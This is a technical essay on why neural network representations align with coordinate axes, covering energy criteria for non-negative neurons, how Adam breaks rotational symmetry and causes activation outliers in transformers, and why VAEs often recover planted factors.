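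Strictly, the condition fails for almost every random sample of continuous variables, even uniform ones. The ellipse touches a vertical line through the leftmost data point, but almost never at the point itself, so a sliver of the ellipse lies outside the hull. This hardly matters for uniform variables, because samples quickly fill in the corners and the best code tilts away from the axes by only about 1/n radians for n samples. Dorrell and colleagues' nonlinear autoencoder and pixel task used variables on a grid, where many observations share each extreme value.

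For Gaussian variables, the hull of a large sample is roughly a circle. In a sample of 10,000 points, the largest value in any given direction averages about 3.85 and varies by about 0.3 from sample to sample. The lowest-energy neurons point in the directions where the sample happens to extend least far. By symmetry, those directions are equally likely to fall at any angle to the planted axes. The energy criterion therefore selects a basis, but that basis carries no information about the planted variables.

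The extremes of signed Laplace variables roughly form a diamond. In a sample of 10,000, the largest value averages about 6.4 along an axis but about 5.5 along a diagonal. A neuron aligned with one variable therefore needs a squared bias of about 41, compared with 30 for a neuron that mixes two equally, so the energy criterion favors mixing.

One-sided exponential variables, which have density e^(−z) for z ≥ 0, behave like the square. Both variables are near zero in many observations, which gives the distribution the corner that matters. At unit gain, an aligned neuron has an energy of 2 and an equal sum of the two variables has an energy of 3. A difference has a far higher energy because of the long tails.

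| Independent variables | Energy criterion for non-negative linear neurons | Linear ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Planted axes | Planted axes |
| Gaussian | A random basis that depends on the sample | No preference |
| Laplace | Blends | Planted axes |
| One-sided exponential | Planted axes | Planted axes |

ICA and the energy criterion conflict in the Laplace row. ICA finds independent directions, while the energy criterion selects directions in which the data don't extend far below their mean. A network that follows the energy criterion can therefore mix variables even when the data completely determine their axes.

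Rare extremes may matter less in practice, because real networks don't have to reconstruct every point. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which appeared 1% of the time. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, the neurons separated the variables. With a weaker penalty, the network left errors on the rare point and mixed the variables. A network that reconstructs the rarest Laplace or Gaussian values poorly would probably keep the preferences in the table, since the density contours closer to the centre are also diamonds and circles.

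### A test with planted one-sided variables

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, tested the one-sided case with classification instead of reconstruction. Their data-generating process first draws a class label y, then draws each latent variable i independently from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ(y). An invertible map g turns the latent variables into observations. The learner trains an encoder and a linear classifier together on the labels.

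If the representation has enough dimensions, every classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss uses a linear function of the latent variables. This much leaves the axes open. To fix them, Zhou and Klindt assume that

- the latent variables and the neurons' activities are never negative, and there are exactly as many neurons as variables;
- all classes are equally common, and the product of a class's rates is the same for every class;
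- the total variance of the representation within classes has a fixed value C, and the learner picks the solution with the least energy.

Under these assumptions, each neuron equals one latent variable times a positive constant. The proof starts from the linear form h(z) = Az. Since A must turn non-negative inputs into non-negative outputs, none of its entries can be negative. An exponential variable's mean equals its standard deviation, so the energy works out as

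E‖h‖² = 2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ<ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[rᵢrₖ],

where rᵢ = 1/λᵢ(y) is the mean of variable i in class y. None of the terms in the sum can be negative, so the energy is lowest when every row of A has a single nonzero entry. Zhou and Klindt call these latent variables sparse, but exact zeros play no part in the proof. It depends on the variables being one-sided. Having exactly as many neurons as variables also rules out the paired neurons of the counterexample on the square. (The paper has a separate theorem about recovering truly sparse variables from fewer dimensions.)

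The main experiment used five latent variables and 100 classes. Zhou and Klindt tested exponential variables and points on a sphere, each with a linear output layer and with a ReLU output layer, and ran each of the four combinations with ten seeds. Linear recovery was nearly perfect in all four. Only exponential variables with a ReLU output layer approached one variable per neuron, as measured by MCC. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of sign, because points on a sphere can have negative coordinates and exponential variables can't be negative.

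Alignment took far longer than linear recovery. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, three of ten ReLU runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates, and the median final score was 0.88. The largest entry in a row of a random five-dimensional rotation averages 0.74, so most of these runs had moved towards the axes without reaching them. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten runs passed 0.90, after a median of 133,500 updates. Weight decay favors small activations, as the theorem's energy constraint does, but the two are not the same.

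Zhou and Klindt then relaxed their assumptions one at a time, starting from the version with weight decay, which had an MCC of 0.994.

| Change | MCC |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 between latent variables within a class | 0.968 |
| Gamma or Weibull instead of exponential variables | 0.990 or 0.984 |
| Log-normal variables | 0.668 |
| Products of rates that differ strongly between classes | 0.662 |
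| The same, with a classifier that has bias terms | 0.962 |
| Signs flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Signs flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Linear output instead of ReLU | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

The MCC of 0.049 for flipped signs doesn't test the deduction that signed Laplace variables favor mixing. Random signs carry no information about the class, so the best classifier needs only the size of each variable. An encoder with a separate neuron for each size would still have an MCC near zero against the signed variables when half the signs are flipped. Rotation alone can't explain the score, because any linear recovery of five uncorrelated variables has an MCC of at least 0.2.

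### The activation function's own axes

A ReLU normally acts on each neuron separately, so these experiments can't distinguish the neurons' axes from the axes along which the activation function acts. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* separated the two in its digit network and found that the activations lined up with the activation function's axes. Other autoencoders in the paper, trained on digits or small colour photographs, showed the same general pattern.

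The method sweeps a cone through the planes spanned by pairs of special directions and measures the fraction of activation vectors inside it. In the digit network, the cone had a half-angle of about 26 degrees. If activations cluster around the special directions, this fraction peaks whenever the cone passes one of them. The trained network showed clear peaks, but the untrained one did not. At the peaks, the cone contained close to 90% of the data in some planes and almost none in others.

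Several precautions make the activation function the likely cause of the clustering. The encoder had no activation function before the layer under study, so tanh could not have produced the clusters directly by squashing values. Training used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights, and no normalization or weight penalty, so none of these choices singled out a basis. The clustering arose without an energy penalty, and with tanh, which allows negative values. However, it shows only where the activations lie. An experiment with planted variables and a rotated activation function could also test whether each special direction follows a single variable.

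The most surprising entry in Zhou and Klindt's table is the MCC of 0.968 for a linear output with weight decay. Neither a linear output layer nor weight decay, which penalizes a sum of squares, favors the neurons' axes. The alignment must therefore come from the initial weights or the optimizer. The optimizer is the more likely cause, because Zhou and Klindt trained their networks with Adam, which lacks the rotational symmetry of plain gradient descent.

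## Does the optimizer choose a basis?

Language models show an effect similar to the one in Zhou and Klindt's run with a linear output layer. Nothing in a transformer's architecture should make some coordinates of its main activation vector differ from other directions, yet a few coordinates have enormous values. Most of the evidence on whether the optimizer causes such effects comes from attempts to explain these values.

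### One step in two coordinate systems

Gradient descent changes the weights by −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. After the usual correction for starting both averages at zero, the first step has m = g and v = g². Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by almost exactly η, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

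Suppose a loss depends on two weights, its gradient is (3, 1), and the learning rate η is 0.1. We can describe the same loss in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, u₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and u₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, where the gradient is (2.83, −1.41).

| | Step in the original coordinates | Step in the turned coordinates | Turned step, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.30, −0.10) | (−0.28, 0.14) | (−0.30, −0.10) |
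| Adam | (−0.10, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (−0.14, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in either basis. Adam's steps in the two bases have the same length but point 45 degrees apart, even though the loss and the starting point are the same.

Squaring is the cause. If we square the entries of (3, 1) and then rotate, we get (7.07, −5.66), which can't be an average of squares because one entry is negative. If we rotate first and then square, we get (8, 2). Singh points out that reordering the weights or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem, because squaring removes signs and treats every position alike. Adam therefore singles out a set of axes, but only up to a signed permutation.

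### Outliers in the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each of its many layers takes in this vector through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. Changes in these matrices can compensate for any rotation of the stream, so a feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

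Tim Dettmers found that large transformers break this expectation, with some coordinates reaching values up to 20 times larger than any other. To find out why such outliers lie along coordinate axes, Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a batch of 128 text sequences.

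To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues measured excess kurtosis. They computed it over the coordinates of each token's vector and then averaged over tokens, whereas earlier sections computed it for one variable over many samples. If features point in random directions, the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian and the excess kurtosis is about zero. The model's activations were far from Gaussian, but after a random rotation the same activations had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly zero.

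Excess kurtosis cannot detect whether Gaussian features align with the axes. A layer that carries 1,000 independent Gaussian variables, one per coordinate, scores zero despite perfect alignment, whereas with Laplace variables it would score 3. A high score also does not mean that most features align with the axes. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates, a single coordinate 20 times the typical size of the rest produces an excess kurtosis of about 71.

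Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. LayerNorm, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Both steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that does neither left the tails as heavy as before, or slightly heavier. They also tested rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates, but rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss.

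The most informative experiment used fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. In one model, every layer used the same rotation R, so each layer's weights multiplied Rx instead of the stream vector x. The coordinates of Rx had heavy tails, about as strong as those in the ordinary model, but the coordinates of x did not. In a second model, every read and write had its own rotation, and only small tails appeared. Both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one.

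The outliers thus follow the coordinates in which the weights are stored and grow large only when many layers share those coordinates. Adam was the most likely remaining cause because it normalizes the update of each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively because they had not trained a model without it.

### Replacing Adam

Comparing optimizers takes little compute on a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Training with Adam raises the network's excess kurtosis above 100. Momentum gradient descent, which is equivariant, keeps it near zero but takes about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

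One small model can show that neither the architecture nor the data makes outliers necessary at that level of loss, and that changing the optimizer is enough to remove them in this setup. Whether Adam is the only cause and whether larger models behave the same way remain open. The comparison also doesn't show which property of Adam matters, because the two optimizers differ in how they adapt their step sizes as well as in symmetry.

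Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, separated these properties with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the step back. The step sizes still adapt, but not to individual weights. The table gives results for language models with 130 million parameters. Unless noted otherwise, the models use normalization layers with a single scale and a modified softmax that lets attention heads ignore every token. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 on this scale. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

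| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, a separate scale for each coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is stronger evidence than the comparison with gradient descent. Models trained with the two optimizers predict text about equally well after the same number of steps, and the optimizers differ only in the coordinates Adam uses. The choice of coordinates is therefore enough to produce or remove the outliers in this setup.

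The last two rows show that the choice of optimizer isn't always enough to avoid favoring the axes, because a separate scale for each coordinate singles them out under any optimizer. This agrees with the LayerNorm experiment of Elhage and colleagues, where neither removing the scales nor rotating Adam was enough on its own.

The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. The remaining outliers are mostly in the first token of each text. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 446 for that token and 20 for the others. Some other step presumably breaks the symmetry, but the ablation doesn't identify it.

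### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Some optimizers derive their coordinates from the gradients instead of picking them at random. Shampoo rescales its steps along the eigenvectors of accumulated gradient statistics, and SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that those eigenvectors define. If we rotate the weights, the eigenvectors rotate with them, so no fixed set of axes is special.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested such optimizers on language models with about 130 million parameters. Its version of kurtosis measures how unequal the average sizes of the coordinates are, with a minimum of 1 when they are all equal. In a standard transformer, replacing AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with SOAP reduced this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Raising Adam's ε, which makes the step sizes more equal, reduced it only to 43.6. In a transformer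 with a modified attention mechanism, SOAP reduced it less, from 28.8 to 16.7.

Normalization also affects outliers. He and colleagues designed a transformer without the standard normalization layers, and its kurtosis was 12.0 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP. Yet among the normalization methods they compared, the one with no learned parameters produced the highest kurtosis. Such a layer commutes with rotation, so it can't select axes, but it can affect how large the outliers become once Adam has selected the axes. He and colleagues therefore suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

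Muon takes a matrix of averaged gradients and sets all its nonzero singular values to one, leaving the singular directions unchanged. This operation commutes with rotation, but Muon alone does not remove outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. The excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with the usual form of Muon, in which Adam still trains the embeddings. It fell to 361 when Muon trained the embeddings as well.

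To bring the excess kurtosis close to zero, Park and colleagues made two more changes. They gave each normalization layer a single scale, and they added learned matrices next to the embeddings to spread large values across coordinates. With both changes, it was 0.04, even though Adam still trained the embeddings. With only one, it was 67 or 703, depending on which change they kept. The embeddings matter because their columns are the coordinates of the residual stream. If Adam trains them directly, it can single out the same coordinates for every later layer. The full recipe also kept the kurtosis near zero in a run of one trillion tokens.

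The choice of optimizer seems to matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in fine-tuning and reports only slightly lower activation kurtosis for Muon on four benchmarks. Fine-tuning probably changes a model too little to remove outliers that formed earlier.

### Does the choice of coordinates change what a network learns?

A network can have large values on some coordinates without computing a different function. Singh tested this with models W = UVᵀ, where the loss depends only on the product. As with the earlier linear layers, rotating both factors to UQ and VQ leaves W unchanged and turns each factor's gradient G into GQ.

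For rules that use only the current gradient, Singh gives an exact criterion, based on earlier work on equivariant functions. The rule is equivariant if and only if its update has the form

H(GGᵀ) · G

for some matrix-valued function H. The product GGᵀ stays the same when G becomes GQ, so the update simply gains the factor Q. Any fixed nonlinear function of the individual entries fails the criterion, including the sign function to which Adam reduces on its first step. Gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon are equivariant, and so is "scalar-Adam", which uses a single average of squared gradients for all weights.

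Singh then ran nine optimizers on a recovery problem. The target was a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, which has 231 degrees of freedom, and the learner received 462 random linear measurements of it. Infinitely many matrices fit those measurements, so the optimizer determines which one the learner finds. The error is the distance between the learned matrix and the target, divided by the target's norm.

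| Optimizer | Equivariant | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 |
| Signum (signs of averaged gradients) | No | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 |

The two groups separate cleanly, but symmetry explains only part of the difference. Singh interpolated between Adam and scalar-Adam by replacing Adam's denominator with

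(√v + ε)^p · (s + ε)^(1−p),

where s is the root mean square of √v over all weights. As p fell from 1 to 0, the error fell steadily from 0.57 to 0.20. This change makes the step sizes more equal and restores the symmetry at the same time. To separate the two effects, Singh gave all the weights in each row of a factor a common step size. That restores equivariance but still allows rows to differ, and it reduced the error only to 0.46. Breaking the symmetry thus accounts for about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and unequal step sizes for the rest.

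There are also clear exceptions. When Singh doubled the training time, signum recovered larger matrices almost perfectly despite failing the test. Shampoo with a fixed damping constant passed it but did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. For the table, Singh selected the learning rate that gave each optimizer its lowest error, but at its fastest successful learning rate, Muon's error was 0.91. Equivariance determines whether rotating the starting point can change the outcome, but does not guarantee a good outcome. The error also measures recovery of the whole matrix, not whether the columns of U or V follow planted variables.

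Attention heads have the same symmetry, because their scores depend only on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair started as exactly the same function, but one had rotated query and key matrices. After one Adam step, their outputs differed by 0.4%, about 10,000 times as much as in a control pair that differed only by tiny random perturbations. By the end of training, their outputs differed by 77% and their query-key products by 56%, although both networks were about equally accurate.

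Pairs trained with momentum gradient descent or scalar-Adam matched up to rounding error throughout training. With Muon, the rotated pair drifted apart late in training, but the control pair drifted just as far, so numerical instability explains the drift. An arbitrary choice of coordinates inside a head can therefore substantially change the function that training with Adam produces.

### Rotating the weights and rotating the data

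If Adam depends on the stored coordinates, it may also benefit from them. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks while Adam operated in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 language model and by 96% for an image transformer. It hardly affected a ResNet, an older type of image network.

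Rotating the weights into each output neuron separately did not harm training. Rotating the weights out of each input neuron slowed it, and rotating whole layers slowed it more. In these networks, Adam's speed apparently depends more on keeping the output neurons separate than on the coordinates of the input to each neuron. Elhage and colleagues saw no slowdown in their rotated models, but they rotated only the residual stream, whereas a global rotation mixes weights from different layers.

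Maes and colleagues also ran Adam in coordinates derived from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient. GPT-2 learned faster in these coordinates than in the standard basis, so the standard coordinates aren't the best ones either.

Rotating the data can have the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. DePavia and colleagues studied a two-dimensional classification problem with two Gaussian clusters in one class and a single cluster in the other. The ideal boundary between the classes is bent. A small ReLU network trained with Adam learns a boundary close to it, while one trained with gradient descent learns a straight line. When the data is rotated by only 5.6 degrees, the network trained with Adam also learns a straight line, and it is a worse one than the network trained with gradient descent learns.

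They prove a version of this for sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, opposite to the sign of its gradient. For every nontrivial rotation, there is a problem of this kind on which the rotation changes the boundary from bent to the straight line x₁ = −x₂. A rough calculation suggests why. In the original orientation, the average of each class lies on the first axis, so the second entry of a neuron's gradient is small. Its sign can therefore differ between neurons, which can then move along either diagonal. A tilt gives that entry the same sign for all neurons that support the same class, so they move along one diagonal.

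Sign descent depends strongly on the input axes, but the directions it favors in this example are equal blends of the two inputs. An optimizer that breaks rotational symmetry therefore does not necessarily produce neurons that each represent a single variable.

DePavia and colleagues restored Adam's advantage by first rotating the weights into the basis formed by the eigenvectors of the average outer product of the loss gradients. Adam then operates in a basis that comes from the problem rather than from the coordinates used to record the inputs. When the data rotate, these eigenvectors rotate with them, and so does the learned boundary.

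### What the basis belongs to

Adam's special axes are those of the stored weights. In a weight matrix, one set of axes corresponds to the layer's output neurons and the other to its inputs. Whether either set is related to the planted variables depends on how those variables reach the network.

If an experimenter feeds Gaussian latent variables z directly into the first layer, each column of weights multiplies one variable, so Adam can treat z₁ differently from a mixture of z₁ and z₂. If the experimenter first applies a hidden random rotation to z, each column multiplies a mixture of the variables, and alignment with z stays at chance, as the hidden-rotation control requires. When the inputs are images, each column multiplies one pixel, and no column corresponds to an object's position.

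The outliers in language models fit this description. Kaul and colleagues observed that the outliers occupy the same coordinates whatever the text, and suggested that these coordinates are by-products of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature. This leaves open whether the other coordinates carry meaning.

On the output side, Adam can make the neurons' axes special even in a linear layer, but something else must make the planted directions special. In Zhou and Klindt's experiment, the distribution of the one-sided exponential variables reveals their axes, and Adam could have made the neurons' axes special too, which would explain why the two aligned. Repeating the run with gradient descent and with OrthoAdam would test this explanation. If the alignment disappeared in both cases, Adam's dependence on the neurons' coordinates would be the likely cause. If the alignment survived with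 OrthoAdam, something else would have to explain it.

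## Why do variational autoencoders often find the planted factors?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses each observation to a few noisy numbers, or coordinates, and then reconstructs the observation from them. On the standard synthetic image sets, single coordinates often follow single planted variables (called factors in this literature), such as the colour of a wall or the size of an object. This is surprising because the training objective compares the coordinates with a standard Gaussian, which looks the same in every direction, so each coordinate might be expected to be an arbitrary blend of factors.

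For each observation, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every latent coordinate j. Training adds independent Gaussian noise with these variances to the means, passes the result to the decoder, and minimizes

reconstruction error + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the standard Gaussian. It is zero for a coordinate that contains only standard Gaussian noise. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and adjustable in a β-VAE.

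If the encoder could add Gaussian noise with any covariance, we could rotate the means and the noise together, let the decoder undo the rotation, and get the same loss. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) prove this for the idealized objective in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. But the encoder outputs only one variance per coordinate, so it can't produce noise that is correlated across coordinates, and rotating noise with unequal variances creates such correlations. Designers probably chose this restriction because it makes the KL term easy to compute, but it also gives the latent space a privileged basis.

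### What 12,600 models showed

Locatello and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem for unsupervised recovery, also measured how reliably VAEs' latent variables matched the planted factors. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven image sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

One of their scores was the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it finds the two coordinates with the most information about that factor, takes the difference between their amounts of information, and divides it by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors. A coordinate that follows a factor nonlinearly can get the maximum score. If two coordinates each mix two factors at 45 degrees, the score is close to zero because both coordinates are equally informative about each factor.

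The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. With a good seed, a poor setting often scored higher than a good setting did with a bad seed.

Locatello and colleagues also could not find a way to pick the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and estimates of dependence were not consistently related to the scores. They then tried reusing settings that had worked before. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, a model trained with such settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when both the dataset and the score were different.

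These results describe the methods of 2018. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different scores do not always agree on which representations separate the factors. Both versions recommend that researchers state which built-in preferences their methods rely on. The study gave reason to doubt the usual candidate, independence of the coordinates. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated, but they also made the means, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated.

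### How independent noise selects directions

Rolínek and colleagues attribute the preference to the noise a VAE adds to its latent coordinates. They start from a pattern familiar to practitioners. A trained VAE fills some coordinates with pure noise, which the decoder ignores, and adds very little noise to the others, called active coordinates. For the active coordinates, σⱼ² is negligible next to −log σⱼ², so it can be dropped from the KL term. In their experiments, the simplified term stayed within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training.

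Let the decoder be linear, and let cⱼ be the change in the observation when coordinate j increases by one. Because the noise is independent across coordinates, it adds an average squared error of

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖².

Less noise means less error, but it raises the KL term through −log σⱼ². Suppose the sum of these logarithms is fixed, like a budget for precision. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

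Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖² ≥ d · (Πⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²)^(1/d),

with equality when every coordinate contributes the same error. The network therefore spends most of its precision on the coordinates with the largest effects.

Once it has done so, the error depends only on the product of the column lengths ‖cⱼ‖. Rotating the latent space changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, and equals it only if the columns are orthogonal. The error is therefore lowest when the coordinates change the observation in perpendicular directions.

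Two factors with perpendicular effects of lengths a and b show how strong the preference is. If the latent coordinates are rotated by an angle t from the factors, the squared product of the column lengths is

a²b² + ¼(a² − b²)² sin² 2t.

With a = 2 and b = 1, a 45-degree rotation raises the error from noise by 25%. In a worked example by Rolínek and colleagues, one effect is about four times the other, and the same rotation raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4. Their starting columns are not quite perpendicular, so rotating them about 5 degrees from their starting position would lower the error from 24.5 to 23.2.

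For nonlinear decoders, the argument applies to the decoder's Jacobian at each data point. By the theorem, the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at every optimum of a simplified problem, where the latent space may rotate separately at each data point while the rest of the loss stays fixed. A real network has to fit these local rotations into one smooth map, so training favors orthogonal columns but does not guarantee them.

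Orthogonality alone doesn't fix the axes even in the linear case, because the decoder could use any set of perpendicular directions and let the latent coordinates be correlated. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) explains what does fix them. The KL term also gives every active coordinate unit variance, so each column's length equals the standard deviation of the data in its direction. The product of these standard deviations is smallest for the principal directions of the data, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. A linear VAE therefore performs principal component analysis (PCA).

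In linear ICA with eight latent variables, the covariances leave 28 angles undetermined. Requiring each pair of columns in the mixing matrix to be orthogonal supplies the 28 missing equations, one per pair.

### Controls, and what happens when effects are equal

Rolínek and colleagues compared β-VAEs with two controls that lack the restriction on the noise. One was a β-VAE whose encoder can output correlated noise, and the other was a plain autoencoder with no noise. Their disentanglement score resembles MIG but measures how well each coordinate predicts a factor. Their measure of distance to orthogonality is zero when the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns. The linear world in the table is a square stretched to twice its length along one side and embedded in three dimensions.

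| Model | dSprites: score | dSprites: distance | Linear world: score | Linear world: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 | – | – |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 | – | 0.79 |

The β-VAE with correlated noise is the more informative control, because it keeps the Gaussian prior and still loses the alignment. The score of 0.71 in the linear world also shows how easily chance matches can score high in two dimensions. In repeated β-VAE runs on dSprites, runs with more orthogonal Jacobians scored higher.

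The formula above predicts that the preference disappears when a = b. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by changing how far they stretched the square. The second column of this table comes from the formula, and the others are their measurements.

| Ratio of the two effects | Extra noise error at 45° | Score | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
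| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

At a ratio of 1.0, repeated runs ended at arbitrary rotations. The data still contained enough information to find the axes, because linear ICA can recover the sides of a square. A linear VAE can't use that information, because the axes it finds depend only on the covariance of the data. For the same reason, it can find the axes of Gaussian factors, which ICA can't do.

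| Independent factors with perpendicular linear effects | Linear ICA | Linear β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, unequal effects | Planted axes | Planted axes |
| Uniform, equal effects | Planted axes | No preference |
| Gaussian, unequal effects | No preference | Planted axes |
| Gaussian, equal effects | No preference | No preference |

The experiments cover the uniform rows. The Gaussian rows follow from Zietlow and colleagues' theorem, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

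### Changing the images but not the factors

If this explanation is right, a β-VAE succeeds on an image set because the designers happened to choose factors that match its principal directions. In nonlinear networks, the directions that matter are local. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cloud of points made of small clusters that are tilted relative to the whole cloud. A linear VAE aligned with the whole cloud, while a nonlinear one aligned with the clusters. A change to the data too small to affect the overall variance might therefore redirect a nonlinear VAE.

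To test this, they trained β-VAEs repeatedly on the same images and kept the run that separated the factors best and the run that separated them worst. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from its factors. The pattern had to make images easier to reconstruct from the worst run's codes and harder to reconstruct from the best run's codes. It left the factors unchanged, and on 3DShapes it could change no pixel by more than 0.175 on a scale from zero to one.

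New models trained on the altered images had the following MIG scores, averaged over ten seeds. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random pixel noise with the same maximum size as the alterations.

| Method on 3DShapes | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
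| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the β-VAE lost nearly all its advantage. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also penalize dependence between coordinates, but their scores still fell. SlowVAE and PCL both use the order of images in a sequence, and such information can provably identify the factors. SlowVAE's score still fell by three quarters, while the score of PCL, which has no VAE-style noise, hardly changed. The factors were therefore still recoverable from the altered images.

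The evidence from dSprites is weaker. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the designed pattern, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, probably by hiding minor factors such as orientation. FactorVAE did slightly worse with random noise than with the designed pattern. The size of the effect also depends on which measure is used. On 3DShapes, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement, another common measure, fell from 0.73 to 0.43 with the designed pattern and to 0.56 with random noise.

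Retuning didn't fix the models. Stronger regularization raised some scores, but only when so many coordinates were inactive that the networks could no longer represent every factor.

The experiment also helps explain the large differences between seeds. The bad runs on the original 3DShapes images all mixed wall colour and orientation in much the same way. Colour became an angle in the plane of two coordinates, and orientation became the distance from the centre. Runs with different seeds therefore seem to reach one of a few competing solutions rather than arbitrary blends. According to Zietlow and colleagues, Duan and colleagues built on the PCA explanation in 2020 to develop a method for selecting models without labels.

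This is strong evidence that the match on 3DShapes came from the construction of the images. We can't infer from it how often natural images have the same structure, because the pattern was designed to mislead VAEs, and Zietlow and colleagues leave that question open. Some everyday factors clearly lack perpendicular effects. If a long bar is tilted at 45 degrees, for example, moving it right can change almost the same pixels as moving it up, so a VAE would tend to encode movement along and across the bar instead.

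### Penalties in linear autoencoders

Linear autoencoders show what is needed to fix the axes without noise. An encoder matrix W₁ compresses the data and a decoder matrix W₂ reconstructs it. As in the linear networks of earlier sections, only the product W₂W₁ matters, so the latent coordinates are determined only up to an invertible matrix. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, 2019) and Bao, Lucas and colleagues (*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, 2020) worked out how much of this freedom different L2 penalties remove.

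| Penalty on squared weights | What remains free at the optimum |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| On the product W₂W₁ | Any invertible matrix |
| Equal, on W₁ and W₂ separately | Any rotation or reflection |
| Different for each latent coordinate | The sign of each coordinate |

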